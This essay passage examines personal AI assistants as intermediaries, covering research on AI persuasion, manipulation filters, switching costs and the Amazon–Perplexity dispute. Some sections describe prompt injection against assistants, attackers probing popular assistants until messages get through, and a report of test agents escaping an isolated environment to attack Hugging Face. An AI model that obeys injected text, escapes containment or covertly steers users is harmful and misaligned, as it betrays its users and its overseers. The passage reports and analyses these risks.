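Anyone with a good enough computer can download an open model and run it at home. Records of its use then stay there, and no company can change the model's behavior for one person. This protects well against surveillance and individual targeting.

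Running a downloaded model protects less well against censorship than against surveillance, because the model may come with restrictions built in. Liu and colleagues tested two small open models, one American and one Chinese, which together refused 36.8 percent of the requests set in China and 22.2 percent of those set abroad. Restrictions can also pass from one country's models to another's. Kuteynikov and Popovets report that Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro from the Chinese model Qwen. The Russian model could therefore have inherited some Chinese restrictions, though nobody seems to have tested it for them. People can retrain an open model to remove such restrictions, but only if they know about them.

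A model run at home also needs access to current news. If the state blocks independent sites, the model can search only the sites that are left, and it will write a fluent brief from state media. A VPN can restore access, but the user then depends on the VPN as well as the model.

Most people would install a home model through an app store, and the store's operator can block it. Apple removed several VK apps from its store in the summer of 2026, and Russia's competition authority responded with an official warning, according to Jin. The device is another weak point, because a preinstalled assistant with enough permissions might see what is on the screen even if the owner uses a different model. Yandex says Alisa AI can access data only with the owner's explicit permission and within Android's security limits.

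Russia's AI law can also apply to small models. It covers general-purpose models with at least 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behavior), and Kuteynikov and Popovets note that this can include models that run on local hardware. The law's duties fall mainly on developers, so it doesn't make running these models at home a crime, but it could discourage companies from distributing them in Russia.

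A skilled and determined person can get around most of this with a retrained model, a VPN on the router and a separate phone for Max. But censorship can work without stopping such people. Liu and colleagues cite the political scientist Margaret Roberts, who found that making information harder to get deters many people even when the determined still reach it. A government could leave home models alone and still use the assistants that come with phones to shape what most people read.

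## AI persuaders against AI filters

Even if no provider, advertiser or government interferes with an assistant, outsiders will try to get past it. Scammers, campaigns and sellers can use AI to write to its user. The assistant reads their messages first, so it could stop the ones that would mislead. How well this works depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning whether attackers or defenders have the advantage at equal capability or cost. An ordinary assistant can protect its user from an equally capable persuader if defenders have the advantage, but if attackers do, the user needs an assistant considerably better than the attacker's AI.

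### Argument and manipulation

A filter has to distinguish bad persuasion from acceptable persuasion, because blocking every persuasive message would block most political messages. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits their biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage their ability to decide for themselves.

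An email opposing the hospital's night closure because the next emergency department is 25 minutes away is rational persuasion. Inventing a dead patient to make the same case is manipulation, even if the closure is a bad idea, because the definition concerns how a message persuades, not whether its conclusion is right. Sound argument can also do harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who has good reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal but doesn't know the child is allergic to an ingredient.

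They concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, since a fitness coach may mix medical evidence with body shaming in one conversation. Selective but true messages are probably the hardest for a filter to handle. The email about the hospital might leave out the two extra daytime doctors. Advocates routinely make such omissions, and few people would want their assistant to block every one-sided email. But an AI that searched thousands of true facts for the five most likely to persuade one reader would come close to manipulating that reader without writing a false sentence.

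### How persuasive AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can out-argue people. In four experiments, AI models and human persuaders held text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who picked the policy issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. On a 100-point scale, the debaters shifted opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9.

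In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for that charity for seven years, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's lead seems to come from volume. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. An AI held to human speed and length only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted one. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and the share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had made things up.

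When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The strongest models in these experiments, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are older than the ones available now.

These results suggest that a filter could help by checking a persuader's claims, which a reader facing 37 of them in 15 minutes can't do, and by shortening the persuader's messages. Shortening may not be enough, though. In *Just the Facts* (2026), which tested how AI talks people out of conspiracy theories, telling the AI to be brief halved its word count and removed a third of its claims without detectably weakening its effect.

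### Getting people to listen

Participants in these experiments had agreed to have a conversation, but outside a study a persuader first has to get people to reply. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. Of those targeted, 1.7 percent replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 voters would produce 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations.

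Tadepalli also points out that Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of spending on AI-generated ads and still underperformed their polls. This is weaker evidence, since polls can be wrong for many reasons and ads differ from conversations. AI might still make campaigning somewhat cheaper. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, once the cost of reaching people is included.

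An AI persuader that people already talk to every day doesn't have to win their attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much such a persuader changes political views in a study of 3,160 people, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

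This is reassuring about chatbots and suggests that the short experiments overstate the danger. It is less reassuring about a personal AI intermediary, because the chatbot had to wait for users to raise the subject, while an assistant that writes a morning brief can raise it every day and leave out opposing views.

### Can an equally capable defender keep up?

In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published a story about AI going wrong in which AI could still defend most people against AI-powered persuasion. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, asked how people would avoid hostile messages without cutting off everyone they didn't trust.

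Christiano replied that people would ignore most strangers, and that attackers usually can't force anyone to read anything. Automated systems would look at each message first and tell the recipient what effect it was meant to have. His main argument was that if a manipulator can predict that a message will probably make him do something for a reason he wouldn't endorse, an equally smart defender can make the same prediction and flag the message. Senders would also put down deposits or accept legal liability, so attacks would cost them something even if the defender noticed them late or caught only a few. He acknowledged that a defender has to guard against every kind of attack, while an attacker can choose one.

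Dai asked Christiano to imagine an attacker who tells an AI to talk with him for as long as it takes to get him to adopt some ideology and start spreading it, while avoiding anything his filter would flag. Dai asked how the filter would distinguish this from an ordinary conversation about morality, and what it would tell Christiano.

Dai also considered a defense in which Christiano's AI could keep a model of what Dai would naturally say and treat anything unusual as a sign that someone had manipulated him. But people change their minds for good reasons too. If Dai reached an unexpected conclusion, his own assistant might warn him that mentioning it could get him blocked. Moral progress would then depend more on what filters predicted people would say than on what people thought. If the filters' models were bad, people might not be able to improve them together, because suggesting a change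 would itself look like an attack.

Christiano thought it better to examine what a message does than to guess whether its sender is malicious, so he didn't want a filter of that kind. Recognizing a manipulative message should take about as much skill as producing it. This is clearest when the attacker writes many messages and sends the one it expects to work best, because an equally capable defender would also expect that message to work. The defender could then explain the mistake behind a false claim, or help its user stick to a policy for dealing with threats.

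Dai answered that the attack he feared looks like honest philosophical discussion, except that an AI has optimized it to reach a particular conclusion. It may well depend on a false claim that neither the recipient nor the recipient's AI can recognize as false. To recognize it, they would need to know which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true answers in philosophy. Dai calls this the problem of metaphilosophy and regards it as unsolved.

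### Christiano's model and where it breaks

Christiano offered a simple model with three quantities. X is the judgment a person would reach after ideal reflection, X′ is the judgment they actually reach, and X″ is their AI's best guess at X, which the AI acts on. An attacker sends a message to distort X′, hoping to distort X″ as well.

Suppose the AI knows everything the attacker knows, and call this shared knowledge K. A standard result in probability then gives:

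E(X″ | K) = E(X | K)

E stands for the expected value, or average. The AI's guess after the message is, on average, the same as its guess before, so the attacker can't push the guess in a direction the attacker can predict. For example, an AI expects that its user would, on reflection, give 2 percent of their income to a certain movement. A message then arrives that raises anyone's answer by five percentage points, whether or not the movement deserves it. The user now says 7 percent, but the AI knows the message's effect, so it subtracts five and still acts on 2 percent.

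The model protects only what the assistant does. In the example, the user still believes the 7 percent figure and can write the check without the assistant's help. To protect the user's judgment, the assistant has to warn them before they read the message or withhold it.

Christiano listed three complications himself. First, nobody has a definition of ideal reflection. Second, an AI that defers to its user does more than treat the user's opinion as evidence, and in the example it would arguably have to pay the 7 percent. The third complication breaks the symmetry, because other people's views are also evidence about X, and an attacker may know things about those people that the defender doesn't.

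In his example, this matters when an attacker drafts several things a person might plausibly say and always sends the one that most favors X. Each message is natural by itself, but together they are biased toward X. The defender can tell that a message favors X, but can't see the rejected drafts.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all honest messages on a question favor one side. An honest correspondent would send ten in a row for that side about once in 1,000 times (0.5¹⁰). An attacker who writes five drafts of each message would have a suitable one 97 percent of the time, and could send ten in a row about 73 percent of the time. Ten such messages would therefore be strong evidence of manipulation, and Christiano expected a defender to notice the pattern after a few. But this inference requires the defender to know that honest messages are evenly split. A correspondent who has studied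 the question and found that one side is right would also send ten in a row. Christiano concluded that the problem arises only when the right answer depends on things other people know and the user and their AI don't, or when the user wants to defer to other people.

That describes much of what people read the news for. The symmetry argument seems strong for scams, threats and false factual claims, where an assistant can check what the sender claims. It is much weaker for politics and morality, where people learn from each other and there is no agreed test of good reasoning. The two men were also partly discussing different things, since Christiano had imagined people postponing their hardest moral questions until a dangerous period was over. He still thought the problem might be "too hard for civilization to cope with", even though it didn't look especially hard in principle.

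The argument also assumes that the persuader and the filter are equally capable. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven leading models in experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign ads, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. A campaign can pay for the most persuasive model available, while many of its targets will rely on a free assistant.

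### Barnes's trusted assistant

The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described how an assistant could become the persuader. In her scenario, an assistant gives a person correct and relevant information about daily life, where they can check the answers. They come to see it as wise and, with a probability of about one half, start to prefer its advice to their friends' on questions they can't check. They let it filter the information they receive, including through personalized news summaries.

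Barnes argued that it is easier to train a system to persuade than to explain correctly, because anyone can report whether an answer convinced them, but only an expert can tell whether it was right. An assistant that learns from users' ratings may therefore, without anyone planning it, give them good arguments for what they already think and weak ones for the opposing view.

Siegler's experience already resembles the first half of the scenario, since Siegler stopped reading the inbox once the agents proved good at sorting it. The second half is less certain. Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of covert argument from a chatbot barely persuaded people, but the chatbot didn't choose what they read. Outsiders who can influence a trusted assistant also benefit from its user's trust.

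### Do warnings work?

An assistant that isn't sure whether a message is manipulative can pass it on with a warning. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested an AI label on 1,500 British adults who talked with a persuasive chatbot. The label made no difference, probably because 98 to 99 percent of participants realized they were talking to an AI even without it. Another group also saw the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to hide its goal, and their opinions shifted about half as much.

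Vaguer warnings also work, which is helpful because a filter usually doesn't have access to the instructions given to a stranger's AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 participants only that developers or users can prompt AI models to persuade and that the models may present one side. Telling people which side the AI would argue for made no clear further difference.

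| Warning | Subject | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" label (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | British policy | None: 13.1 points, against 12.6 without a label |
| Label plus the chatbot's instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | British policy | Cut to 6.3 points |
| AI models can persuade and be selective (Orchinik and Rand) | US politics | Cut by about 46 percent |
| This AI will try to persuade you (*Just the Facts*) | Conspiracy theories | No detectable change |

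The last row might be good news. The AI in that study used facts to argue against conspiracy theories, so people may have discounted one-sided political argument while still accepting solid evidence. But the studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

Warnings also have drawbacks. People who saw the chatbot's instructions rated it about five points colder and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. That seems fair for a campaign that hid its purpose, but an assistant that put the same warning on an honest charity's appeal would hurt the charity too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the effect may weaken as people get used to such notices, which would happen quickly if their morning brief always carried one.

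An assistant can also correct false beliefs after a persuader has instilled them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), AI models argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who weren't sure about them. The models could raise or lower belief, and arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage, but later corrections reversed the harm. Telling the models to give only accurate information greatly reduced their ability to promote the theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to try. The accuracy instruction and the refusals depend on whoever runs the persuader, but the user's own assistant could supply the corrections.

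Software can also change what people see without asking them to judge it. A browser extension that Piccardi and colleagues tested on X did this, but it looked for hostility, which is easier to recognize than a calm, selective argument. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of persuasive AI avatars, cites research in which people rarely noticed manipulative turns in a conversation but complied less after a well-timed warning.

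### What a good detector would block

A detector can be accurate and still block far more honest messages than manipulative ones, because most messages are honest. Suppose a person receives 6,000 messages and articles in a month, and one in 200, or 30, are manipulative. If their assistant's detector catches 90 percent of the manipulative items and wrongly flags 2 percent of the honest ones, it will block 27 manipulative items and about 119 honest ones. These rates are invented, and the detector's are generous for something as hard to define as manipulation.

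| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 30 manipulative items | 27 | 3 |
| 5,970 honest items | 119 | 5,851 |

Only 27 of the 146 items the detector flags, or 18 percent, are manipulative. If the assistant deletes every flagged item, the user loses more than four honest items for each manipulative one.

If AI makes manipulation much more common, so that one item in ten is manipulative, the same detector flags 540 of the 600 manipulative items and 108 of the 5,400 honest ones. Now 83 percent of flagged items are manipulative, but 60 manipulative items get through instead of 3. The detector may therefore need a stricter setting during an election than in a quiet month.

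As with spam, a higher threshold would block fewer honest messages but miss more attacks. Some honest messages would still be flagged more often than others. A detector that looks for urgency, emotion and one-sided argument will rarely flag a bank statement, but it may well flag a message from a friend who thinks the user is drinking too much, or from a resident collecting signatures about the hospital. This is a strong reason to label doubtful messages instead of deleting them, at least when they come from real people and don't ask for money or passwords.

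### Attacks on the assistant

An outsider can also try to influence the assistant instead of the user. People ignore most messages from strangers, which protects them from persuasion and explains why so few voters answered the campaign's chatbots. An assistant may read every message and so lack this protection.

In prompt injection, an AI treats text in an email or on a web page as an instruction from its user. This is possible because a language model asked to summarize an email receives the user's request and the email as text in the same input. Training teaches the model to follow the request and treat the email only as material to read, but doesn't guarantee that it will do so every time.

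Approval requests give some protection against an injection that tries to send money or leak private data. They don't help if the injected text makes the assistant put the attacker's item first in a morning brief or drop a rival's. One partial defense is to use two models, where the one that reads strangers' mail can pass only simple facts, such as a date or a price, to the one that can use the user's accounts. That works well for booking a dentist appointment but badly for summarizing a political argument, because the user needs more than simple facts.

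Sellers and campaigns can also write for the assistant without giving it instructions. A hotel might redesign its website so that AI systems are more likely to recommend it, as companies have long done for search engines. It can do this honestly, by publishing clearer prices, or misleadingly, by burying its fees where a model is unlikely to look. The distinction between argument and manipulation therefore applies to influencing software too. Yang's study of AI search systems found that most of their news citations led to a small number of outlets, so an attacker who placed a false story in one of those could reach many people's briefs.

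Shopping agents are an attractive target because they can spend money. In the flight-booking tests by Wu and colleagues, most models usually favored the sponsor, but the company running the assistant had suggested it. An outside seller's text should carry less authority, so those results don't show how often an outsider would succeed. A shopping agent could make a neutral comparison table before every purchase, the defense that worked for Maier and colleagues. This would help against a persuasive sales pitch, but not against a seller who lied about the price or quality listed in the table.

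### Scale, secrecy and repeated tries

A widely used assistant has advantages for both attackers and defenders. An attacker who finds one weakness can exploit it against millions of people. But the provider can see the same suspicious text arriving in thousands of inboxes, and one correction protects every user. People who run their own agents don't get that shared warning, although an attack designed for a popular assistant may not work on theirs.

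Secrecy probably helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers can open an account with a popular assistant and test messages until one works, and the defender never sees the failures, much as Christiano's defender never sees the discarded drafts. Defenders have secrets too, such as what they know about their users and how their filters work. Keeping a filter secret makes this testing harder, but it also makes it harder for outside auditors to check whether the provider is hiding honest messages.

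Repeated attempts favor the attacker unless each failure is penalized. The detector in the earlier example misses one manipulative message in ten. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends ten messages has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and one who sends 30 has a 96 percent chance. Blocking a sender after the first flag would stop these repeated attempts, as long as new identities are hard to get.

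Christiano's deposits would make repeated attempts expensive. Suppose strangers must put down $1 per message and lose it if the detector flags the message. An attacker loses 90 cents per message on average, or about $9 for each one that gets through, while an honest sender loses 2 cents. That would end most mass mailing, but it wouldn't stop a fraud that brings in thousands of dollars, so deposits would have to rise with what the sender asks for.

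Higher deposits would also keep out some honest people. For example, a clerk might want to tell residents anonymously that the council leader steered a contract to a relative. The clerk would be a stranger making an urgent, one-sided accusation, and might be unable to risk the money or give a name.

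## Switching costs, portability and interoperability

A user who stops trusting an assistant, perhaps because it hides cheaper offers or lets scams through, can switch to another. Switching costs are the time, money or quality they lose by moving. Portability is the ability to take their data, such as the assistant's memory, to another provider. Interoperability is the ability of one provider's assistant to work with other companies' services, such as a shop or a social network. Users need both, because even an assistant with a perfect copy of the old one's memory is little help with shopping if the shop blocks it.

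### How much worse a service can get

Suppose a user's assistant and its best rival are equally good, and the user's switching cost is s. If the assistant gets worse by d, the user gains d by switching but bears the cost s, so switching makes sense only when d is greater than s. The provider can therefore let the service decline by up to s without giving the user a reason to leave. If the assistant started out better than its rival, the provider can let it decline further by the size of that lead.

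Suppose switching to a new assistant takes a user six hours of reconnecting accounts and correcting mistakes, and the user values that time at $20 an hour. The new assistant also writes worse briefs for the first three months, which the user counts as a loss of $20 a month. The total switching cost is $180, or $15 a month for a user who looks one year ahead. The current provider could raise its price by almost $15 a month, or add sponsored items that are about as annoying, and the user would still be better off staying. A tool that transferred the old assistant's memory and cut the switching cost by $120 would reduce that margin to $5 a month.

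A company that expects to keep its users has a reason to attract them with a cheap or free service. This may partly compensate users in advance for lock-in, but it doesn't help them once they have settled in.

The calculation also assumes that the user notices the decline. If they notice only a third of it, the service has to become $45 a month worse before it feels $15 worse and they leave. Even with the import tool, they would stay until it was $15 worse. If they notice none of it, they will stay even when leaving is free. Easy switching should therefore restrain price rises and obvious advertising much better than it restrains the omission of stories, which users are less likely to notice.

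Nobody seems to have measured s for AI assistants. Muse's rapid growth shows that trying a new assistant is easy, but not that giving up an old one is. Siegler, who runs three side by side, could presumably drop any of them easily, but few people will set up three. A researcher could estimate s by offering to pay people to use only a rival assistant for a few months and recording how much they ask for.

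### What a user can take along

| What the user has built up | Example | Can it move in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Emails, calendar entries, past chats | Mostly. Mail stays with the mail service, and the main chatbots let users download their chats |
| The assistant's memory | "Her father has heart disease" | Partly, as text |
| Learned preferences | A habit of ranking council news low because she skipped it | Hardly, unless the assistant can put them into words |
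| Permissions | Access to her inbox or her shopping account | No. She has to grant them again |

Claude and Gemini can both import memories from rival assistants. The user usually pastes a prepared request into the old assistant, asking it to list everything it remembers about them, and then pastes the reply into the new one. This works without the old provider's cooperation, but the old provider's model writes the list, and the user can't easily tell what it left out. A download of past chats is more complete, but the new assistant then has to work out what mattered in them.

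Learned preferences are harder to move because they may exist only as numbers inside a ranking system, and a different system can't use those numbers. European data protection law doesn't help much. It gives people a right to take the data they have provided, which regulators read as including records of what they clicked, but not the conclusions a company has drawn about them.

Two open protocols reduce other switching costs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, standardizes how AI applications connect to outside tools and data. If a calendar company builds one MCP connection, any assistant that supports the protocol can use it, so the developer of a small rival assistant doesn't need a separate deal with every service. Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents from different companies describe what they can do and pass each other tasks and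 results. It is designed to let them cooperate without revealing their internal memory.

Neither protocol transfers a user's profile or permissions from one assistant to another. Leaving out permissions is sensible, since few people would want a copied file to include access to their bank account. But it also means that someone who switches has to remember to cancel the old assistant's permissions, or that assistant may keep reading their mail.

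### Amazon v. Perplexity

A protocol also can't make a company deal with an assistant it doesn't want. Amazon has been fighting Perplexity over this because the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site.

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising its assistant Comet as Google's Chrome browser. He alleged that after Amazon blocked Comet in August 2025, Perplexity took less than 24 hours to release a version that got around the block. He also argued that Comet might miss the best price or delivery option, that Perplexity's terms let the company collect passwords and payment details, and that researchers had shown that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection.

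Amazon sued Perplexity that November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. A district court ordered Perplexity to stop in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the order on August 4. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Judge Milan Smith reasoned that the hacking law punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorization, and that it was the user, with the assistant as a tool, who contacted Amazon's servers, not Perplexity's servers. Smith added that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

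The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that site wasn't Amazon. A worse shopping experience seemed too abstract to justify the order, especially as users had chosen the assistant themselves.

This was a narrow victory for assistants. Ten years earlier, the same court had held Power Ventures liable under the same law. The company let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page, and it kept causing messages to go out through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Smith found the earlier case different but did not overrule it, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

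Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On the evening of September 20, Amazon started blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Muse users who tried to shop on Amazon saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions they had agreed to. On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relied on contract law, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.

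### Are the platforms' objections fair?

Amazon's complaints about Muse resemble those about Comet. It told GeekWire that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use stored passwords without seeing them. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is imperfect, because a delivery app runs its own marketplace, while Muse's user already has an Amazon account and is using an agent to access it. The principle would also apply to Amazon, whose own Buy for Me agent shops on other companies' websites.

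The security concern deserves more weight than the court's view of the evidence suggests, because agents can do damage on a large scale. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. About 700 agents carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Those agents were advanced models, not consumer shopping assistants, but a platform that opens itself to outside agents still has reason to identify them.

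Commercial motives are hard to separate from this. In *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, Bishop (2026) describes the dispute as part of a larger fight over who controls the customer relationship when agents do the buying. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest kettle skips the advertisements and recommendations a shopper would otherwise see.

Both sides have a point about disclosure. If agents don't identify themselves, a platform can't tell a helpful one from a malicious one. But Perplexity declined to use a label that, the court noted, would have let Amazon block its assistant. A duty to disclose therefore lets the platform block the agent unless the user also has a right to use the agent there.

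### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a law that combines the two. He released a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on July 21. The details below come from the June draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), but Davis Wright Tremaine describes the same main components in the introduced version.

Under the draft, people could appoint one or more "custodial user agents" to manage their purchases, posts, account settings and other online interactions "on the same terms as a user". The right would apply to platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. These platforms would have to maintain an interface for agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. A platform with its own agent would have to give competing agents functionally equivalent access.

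Platforms could charge for heavy use in proportion to their costs. They could also set security standards, which they would file publicly with the FTC. A platform that blocked an agent for security reasons would have to explain why to the FTC and the agent's provider. The provider would have a provisional 14 days to fix the problem and could appeal to the FTC. Under these rules, Amazon could still exclude an agent that leaked passwords, but it couldn't exclude Muse simply because Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the app.

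In return, agents would owe their users duties like those of a fiduciary. They couldn't benefit themselves at the user's expense, cause foreseeable harm, act against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations, or use the user's data for advertising or profiling. They would also have to take reasonable care and keep real-time records of their actions that the user can see. No contract or consent form could waive these duties, which distinguishes them from promises in a provider's terms. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* explains that providers could still earn money from subscriptions, ads that don't rely on tracking and possibly sales commissions, as long as the user's interests came first.

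Providers would have to register with the FTC before their agents used the interfaces, at first by vouching for themselves. Independent bodies could certify agents, and the FTC could remove providers that broke the rules. When setting fines, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation.

The draft's definition of a platform includes AI services, so ChatGPT would almost certainly qualify if free users count as customers. A rival's agent could then log in for the user and copy the memory ChatGPT holds about them. But the draft gives agents no more access than users have, so the agent couldn't copy preferences that ChatGPT has inferred but doesn't display. A local newspaper with 20,000 subscribers falls far below the threshold and could keep blocking every assistant. The records would cover actions taken on the user's behalf, but it is unclear whether leaving an email out of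 a morning brief counts as one. The draft also treats people who run an agent only for themselves as providers, so they would have to register too.

The bill also doesn't cover an agent that works through the user's own browser, as Comet does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. It leaves open who pays when an agent misreads an instruction or acts on a prompt injection. The firm gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than expected.

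### Goodman's criticisms

*Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, by the law professor Ellen Goodman (2026), supports much of the aim but doubts that anyone can yet enforce the duties. It is feasible to record what an agent did, but no reliable record of why it did so is available. Without one, an auditor may not be able to identify an agent that secretly works for a platform. Goodman doesn't consider this problem fatal, since legal requirements can push companies to develop better auditing.

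An agent also needs accurate information about what its user wants. Someone buying shoes may care about price, working conditions and what their friends will think, and may never have ranked the three. Goodman notes that if the agent picks its provider's brand, a mistake about the user's wishes may be hard to distinguish from favoritism.

Goodman objects to the registry on political grounds. The Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* upheld the president's power to fire the commissioners of independent agencies, which makes the FTC less independent than the bill seems to assume. This is a serious problem for assistants that select news. The FTC's chairman has already warned Google's parent company about how Gmail filters political mail, and a registry would give a future chairman a more direct way to pressure assistant providers. Several independent certifiers would help only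 if the FTC couldn't overrule them for political reasons.

Goodman also regards the bill as limited to commerce, which avoids the hardest free-speech questions but leaves platforms free to favor some communications over others. The draft's wording is somewhat broader, covering social media and messaging as well as shopping.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. U.S. Senate records list Warner as its only sponsor and show that it went to the Commerce Committee the day he introduced it. The Senate has not acted on his earlier bills on the same theme. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) argues that the bill would let startups compete with the largest technology companies on equal terms.

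### From telephones to feeds

| Measure | What it opens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Carterfone* decision (1968) | The US telephone network, to devices that users attach | Took effect |
| Number portability (1996) | A phone number, to rival carriers | Took effect, later for mobile phones too |
| ACCESS Act (2019, again in 2025) | Social media accounts, to rival services and agents | Not passed |
| Middleware | Social media feeds, to filters that users choose | Proposals only |
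| Digital Markets Act | The largest companies' devices and services, to rivals in the EU | In force, but hard to enforce |
| AI AGENT Act (2026) | Large platforms, to registered agents | In committee |

Goodman credits the two telephone rules with making competition possible. *Carterfone* is the closer parallel to Warner's bill, because it let customers attach their own equipment to a monopoly's network, much as the bill would let them attach their own agent to Amazon. Number portability is a less encouraging precedent for moving an assistant's memory, because a phone number is one short string that every carrier interprets the same way, whereas two assistants can interpret "prefers short news" quite differently.

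Warner's ACCESS Act already included agents that would manage a person's accounts, though the 2025 version applied only to platforms with more than 100 million monthly US users, according to PolicyRisk's *ACCESS Act of 2025*. In their middleware proposals, the writer Mike Masnick and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama wanted independent companies to offer filters that sit between a platform and its users. People could then choose how to sort their feeds, without the platform or the government deciding for everyone. A personal AI intermediary that reads a user's feeds is a form of middleware, but it usually filters their mail and news too, so replacing it matters more than replacing a filter for one feed.

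The EU's Digital Markets Act is the only one of the newer measures in force. It requires companies that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers" to let rivals work with certain features of their products and to let users export their data continuously. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings on how Google should give competing AI services the same access to Android features that Gemini has. Goodman cites the Apple and Meta cases as evidence that such rules are hard to enforce, partly because a company can technically comply while making the connection awkward to use. Warner's draft tries to prevent this by prohibiting interface changes that unreasonably undermine access.

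### Moving the mistakes and the secrets

Making an assistant's memory portable also lets its errors carry over to the next assistant. Suppose a user skipped three stories about the town council during a busy week, and her old assistant recorded that she isn't interested in local politics and left out news of a council scandal. If her new assistant imports that record, it will leave out the scandal too, and she may take the second omission as a sign that nothing happened.

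Copying a profile from one assistant to another makes the second less likely to catch what the first misses. Suppose each assistant misses 10 percent of the items that matter to a user. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1 percent of those items. If half of each assistant's misses come from an error in the shared profile, both miss about 5 percent. Without the copied profile, the second assistant's briefs would be worse for a while, but it would catch more of the first one's misses.

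Even an accurate profile can go out of date. Goodman quotes the legal scholars Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher, who warn that an agent trained on past purchases can become "a machine for freezing the self". Someone who switched assistants partly to read more widely would gain little by importing a record of their past preferences.

Moving an assistant's memory to another company also creates privacy risks. A memory file may list a person's illnesses, debts and quarrels on two pages, which a thief can use far more easily than ten years of email. It usually mentions a partner or friends who never agreed to the move. Copying the file doesn't delete the original, so two companies then hold it. A fraudulent assistant could also ask new users to import their memories and then keep the data. To justify registration, Warner's office cites a similar case, the personality quiz app that harvested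 Facebook users' data in the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

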